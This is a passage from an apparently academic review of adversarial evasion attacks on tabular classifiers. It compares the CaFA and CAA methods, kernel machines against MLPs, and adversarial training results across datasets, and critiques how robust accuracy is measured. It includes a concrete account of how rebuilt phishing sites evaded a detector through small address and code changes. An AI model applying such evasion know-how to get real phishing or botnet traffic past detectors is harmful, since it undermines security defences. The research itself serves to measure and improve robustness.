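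"Feasible" also means only that a record satisfies the learned constraints, which are imperfect. Between 5% and 15% of the unaltered test records violate them, depending on the dataset. On Bank Marketing, about a quarter of the records that Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately made impossible still satisfied the constraints. CaFA's feasible success rate on this dataset was about 78% with a small, permissive set of constraints and about 30% with a stricter one.

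A test on real phishing websites avoids this problem. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 sites that their MLP had detected and tried to rebuild each one according to the attack's instructions. Up to about 55% of the sites then evaded the MLP. One did so after they made its address one character longer, removed a digit from the address and added an email function in code that never runs. The page looked the same. The learned constraints didn't help in this test, since the version of CaFA that only kept the number of altered features low did just as well.

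### Gradient steps followed by search

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) relies on rules that people have written down. It converts each one into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the two LCLD rules, the penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

The impossible application with a term of 57.6 months and 14 open accounts out of eight has a penalty of 2.4 for the term plus 6 for the accounts, or 8.4 in total.

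CAA starts with CAPGD, a gradient attack that tries to raise the classifier's loss minus the penalties. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. Its steps are long at first, and it halves them when fewer than three-quarters of the recent ones have improved the objective. Each step also continues part of the previous one, which helps the attack get past minor local maxima. After each step, CAPGD recalculates any feature computed from others, such as a monthly instalment, and brings the record back within the budget.

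If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA runs MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. MOEVA maintains a population of altered versions of the record, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that do best on three measures: a low score for the original class, a short distance and a small penalty. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can cross regions where the gradient is flat or misleading.

The search makes a large difference on CTU, a dataset of network traffic in which the attacker tries to disguise a botnet. CAPGD, which uses gradients alone, didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five networks that Simonetto and colleagues attacked, and all five kept at least 95%. In *TabularBench*, the full CAA reduced TabNet to 0% and another network, VIME, to 40.8%, while the other three stayed above 94%.

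Both studies test attacks on specialised networks for tabular data: TabNet, VIME, TabTransformer, RLN and STG. They report no results for logistic regression, SVMs or plain MLPs. MOEVA could attack any of these three, since it doesn't use gradients.

### Kernel machines under CaFA

Yadav and colleagues used CaFA to compare a fully connected network (an MLP) with two kernel models. Kernel ridge regression computes the same kind of score as a kernel SVM but minimises the squared error, so nearly every training record influences the boundary. A recursive feature machine starts from kernel ridge regression, then adjusts the kernel's distance measure to give more weight to directions in which the score changes quickly. The tabular experiments don't include an SVM.

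The table shows accuracy without an attack and after all three stages of CaFA. The accuracies under attack cover only the altered records that satisfy the learned constraints.

| Dataset | Budget | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | No attack | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| | 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| | 0.03 | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
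| | 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank Marketing | No attack | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| | 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| | 0.03 | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| | 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult | No attack | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| | 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| | 0.03 | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |
| | 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the network on Phishing and Bank Marketing and less robust on Adult. Their results clearly support this for Adult, but on Phishing only the recursive feature machine beats the network at every budget, and on Bank Marketing only kernel ridge regression does.

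Leaving out infeasible records makes even these differences hard to interpret, because each model is tested on a different set of records. Suppose an attack produces 800 feasible records against model A, which misclassifies 320, and 200 against model B, which misclassifies 100. A's accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%, although the attack found more than three times as many usable errors in A. Dividing by all attacked records, as Ben-Tov and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

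On Bank Marketing, before the repair stage, the network's accuracy at a budget of 0.01 was 90.3%, higher than without an attack. After repair, the accuracy of kernel ridge regression on Phishing rose by almost six points when the budget tripled. A larger budget can't make a model more robust, so the set of records must have changed, or the attack must have missed examples.

Uneven classes may also explain kernel ridge regression's result on Bank Marketing. In the version that Ben-Tov and colleagues describe, about 88% of clients didn't buy the service. A model that almost always predicts "no" would have an accuracy close to 88% at any budget, much like the steady 86% in the table. On Adult, kernel ridge regression has an accuracy of 72.4% without an attack, which is lower than that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

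The best evidence for kernel machines comes from the Phishing dataset, where the recursive feature machine is as accurate as the network without an attack and 10 to 21 points more accurate under attack. Gradient masking could explain part of this difference, because CaFA uses gradients and Yadav and colleagues ran their gradient-free attack only on images.

Two MLPs can also differ greatly in accuracy under the same attack. In the experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues, with a budget of 1/30, the MLP's accuracy on feasible records after repair works out at about 59% on Bank Marketing and 47% on Adult. The MLP that Yadav and colleagues trained kept accuracies of 81% and 61% on these datasets at the slightly smaller budget of 0.03. These gaps of 22 and 14 points are about as large as many of the gaps between the MLP and the kernel models.

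Yadav and colleagues did test kernel SVMs on images, where the SVMs were more robust than fully connected networks and a small convolutional network. Even so, on clothing images, PGD with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) lowered the Gaussian SVM's accuracy from 89.6% to 50.7%, and a budget of 20/255 lowered it to 8.3%.

The loss function also seemed to matter. On images of Japanese characters, at a budget of 40/255, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy. Yadav and colleagues give 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM in their main text and 3.9% in an appendix. Both figures are far lower, but the two models were also tuned differently, so the loss may not fully explain the gap.

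Yadav and colleagues also varied the kernel's length scale, which sets its width. With the Laplacian kernel, which falls off with distance rather than squared distance, shorter length scales generally raised robust accuracy but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. The pattern was less regular for the Gaussian kernel. These experiments used kernel ridge regression on images and attacked it only with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples when the kernel is narrow.

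### Adversarial training on tables

*TabularBench* measures how much adversarial training helps specialised networks against CAA. In the table, the first number is robust accuracy after ordinary training and the second is after adversarial training.

| Network | Loans (LCLD) | Phishing links (URL) | Intensive care (WIDS) | Botnets (CTU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 45.9% → 65.1% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
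| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 94.1% → 97.1% |
| VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 40.8% → 94.0% |
| STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 50.3% → 45.2% | 95.3% → 95.1% |
| TabNet | 0.4% → 0.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

In Simonetto and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 15 of these 20 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four, although they write that it improves robust accuracy in all cases. On a fifth dataset, of malware, every network had at least 93% robust accuracy even with ordinary training.

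Some of the changes come from networks that stopped working properly. After adversarial training, TabNet's clean accuracy on the loans was 0%. A model can hardly be wrong about every record in both classes, so the figures must cover only the class that attackers want to escape, such as rejected loans. TabNet had apparently stopped predicting that class. A network that instead predicted this class for every record would score 100% under any attack, so its failure would look like a success. On the intensive care data, TabNet's clean accuracy rose from 79.8% to 98.4%, so it may have become more robust partly by misclassifying more records in the other class.

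RLN's result on the loans is more convincing. Its robust accuracy increased from zero to 63%, while its clean accuracy rose only slightly, from 68.3% to 69.5%. Scholten's mild adversarial training gave an MLP no such benefit.

Adding synthetic records to the training data often helped further, though no method of generating them was always best. A simple method, which mixes half the features of one record with half those of another from the same class, gave the best result in seven of 20 comparisons.

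With logistic regression and the linear SVM, a defender could account for which features an attacker can change during adversarial training, without running an attack. The term ε‖w‖₁ in the worst-case losses would include only those features' weights. Training would then favour features that the attacker can't change, such as the interest rate in the loan example, if they predict the outcome well enough.

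### Whether the rules change the ranking

*TabularBench* provides the broadest evidence that models' robustness rankings under unconstrained attacks don't predict their rankings under attacks limited to feasible records. Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between robustness to the two kinds of attack in networks with ordinary training, but they did find one for three of the five architectures after adversarial training with synthetic records.

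He and colleagues reported the largest gap between logistic regression and the MLP on the Adult dataset. That gap seems to come from fractional values in the category columns, so it would probably narrow if attacks had to use valid categories. An attack that switches whole categories, as CaFA does, might widen the gap again or reverse it.

In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues, the repair stage changed the order of some models. On Bank Marketing at a budget of 0.075, the recursive feature machine was two points behind the network before repair and six points ahead afterwards. On Phishing at a budget of 0.01, repair widened the network's lead over kernel ridge regression from less than one point to 11. Since repair also changes which records count, these shifts can't be attributed to the constraints alone.

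None of these experiments attacked logistic regression or an SVM. If the rules are linear, a mixed-integer program can find the smallest feasible alteration exactly for the two linear classifiers, even with whole numbers and categories, so an attack isn't necessary. Breast Cancer would be a good place to start. Scholten found the linear SVM more vulnerable there than logistic regression, but the attack could enlarge a cell nucleus's radius while shrinking its perimeter. Requiring the two to move together would prevent this, and the SVM might no longer be easier to fool.
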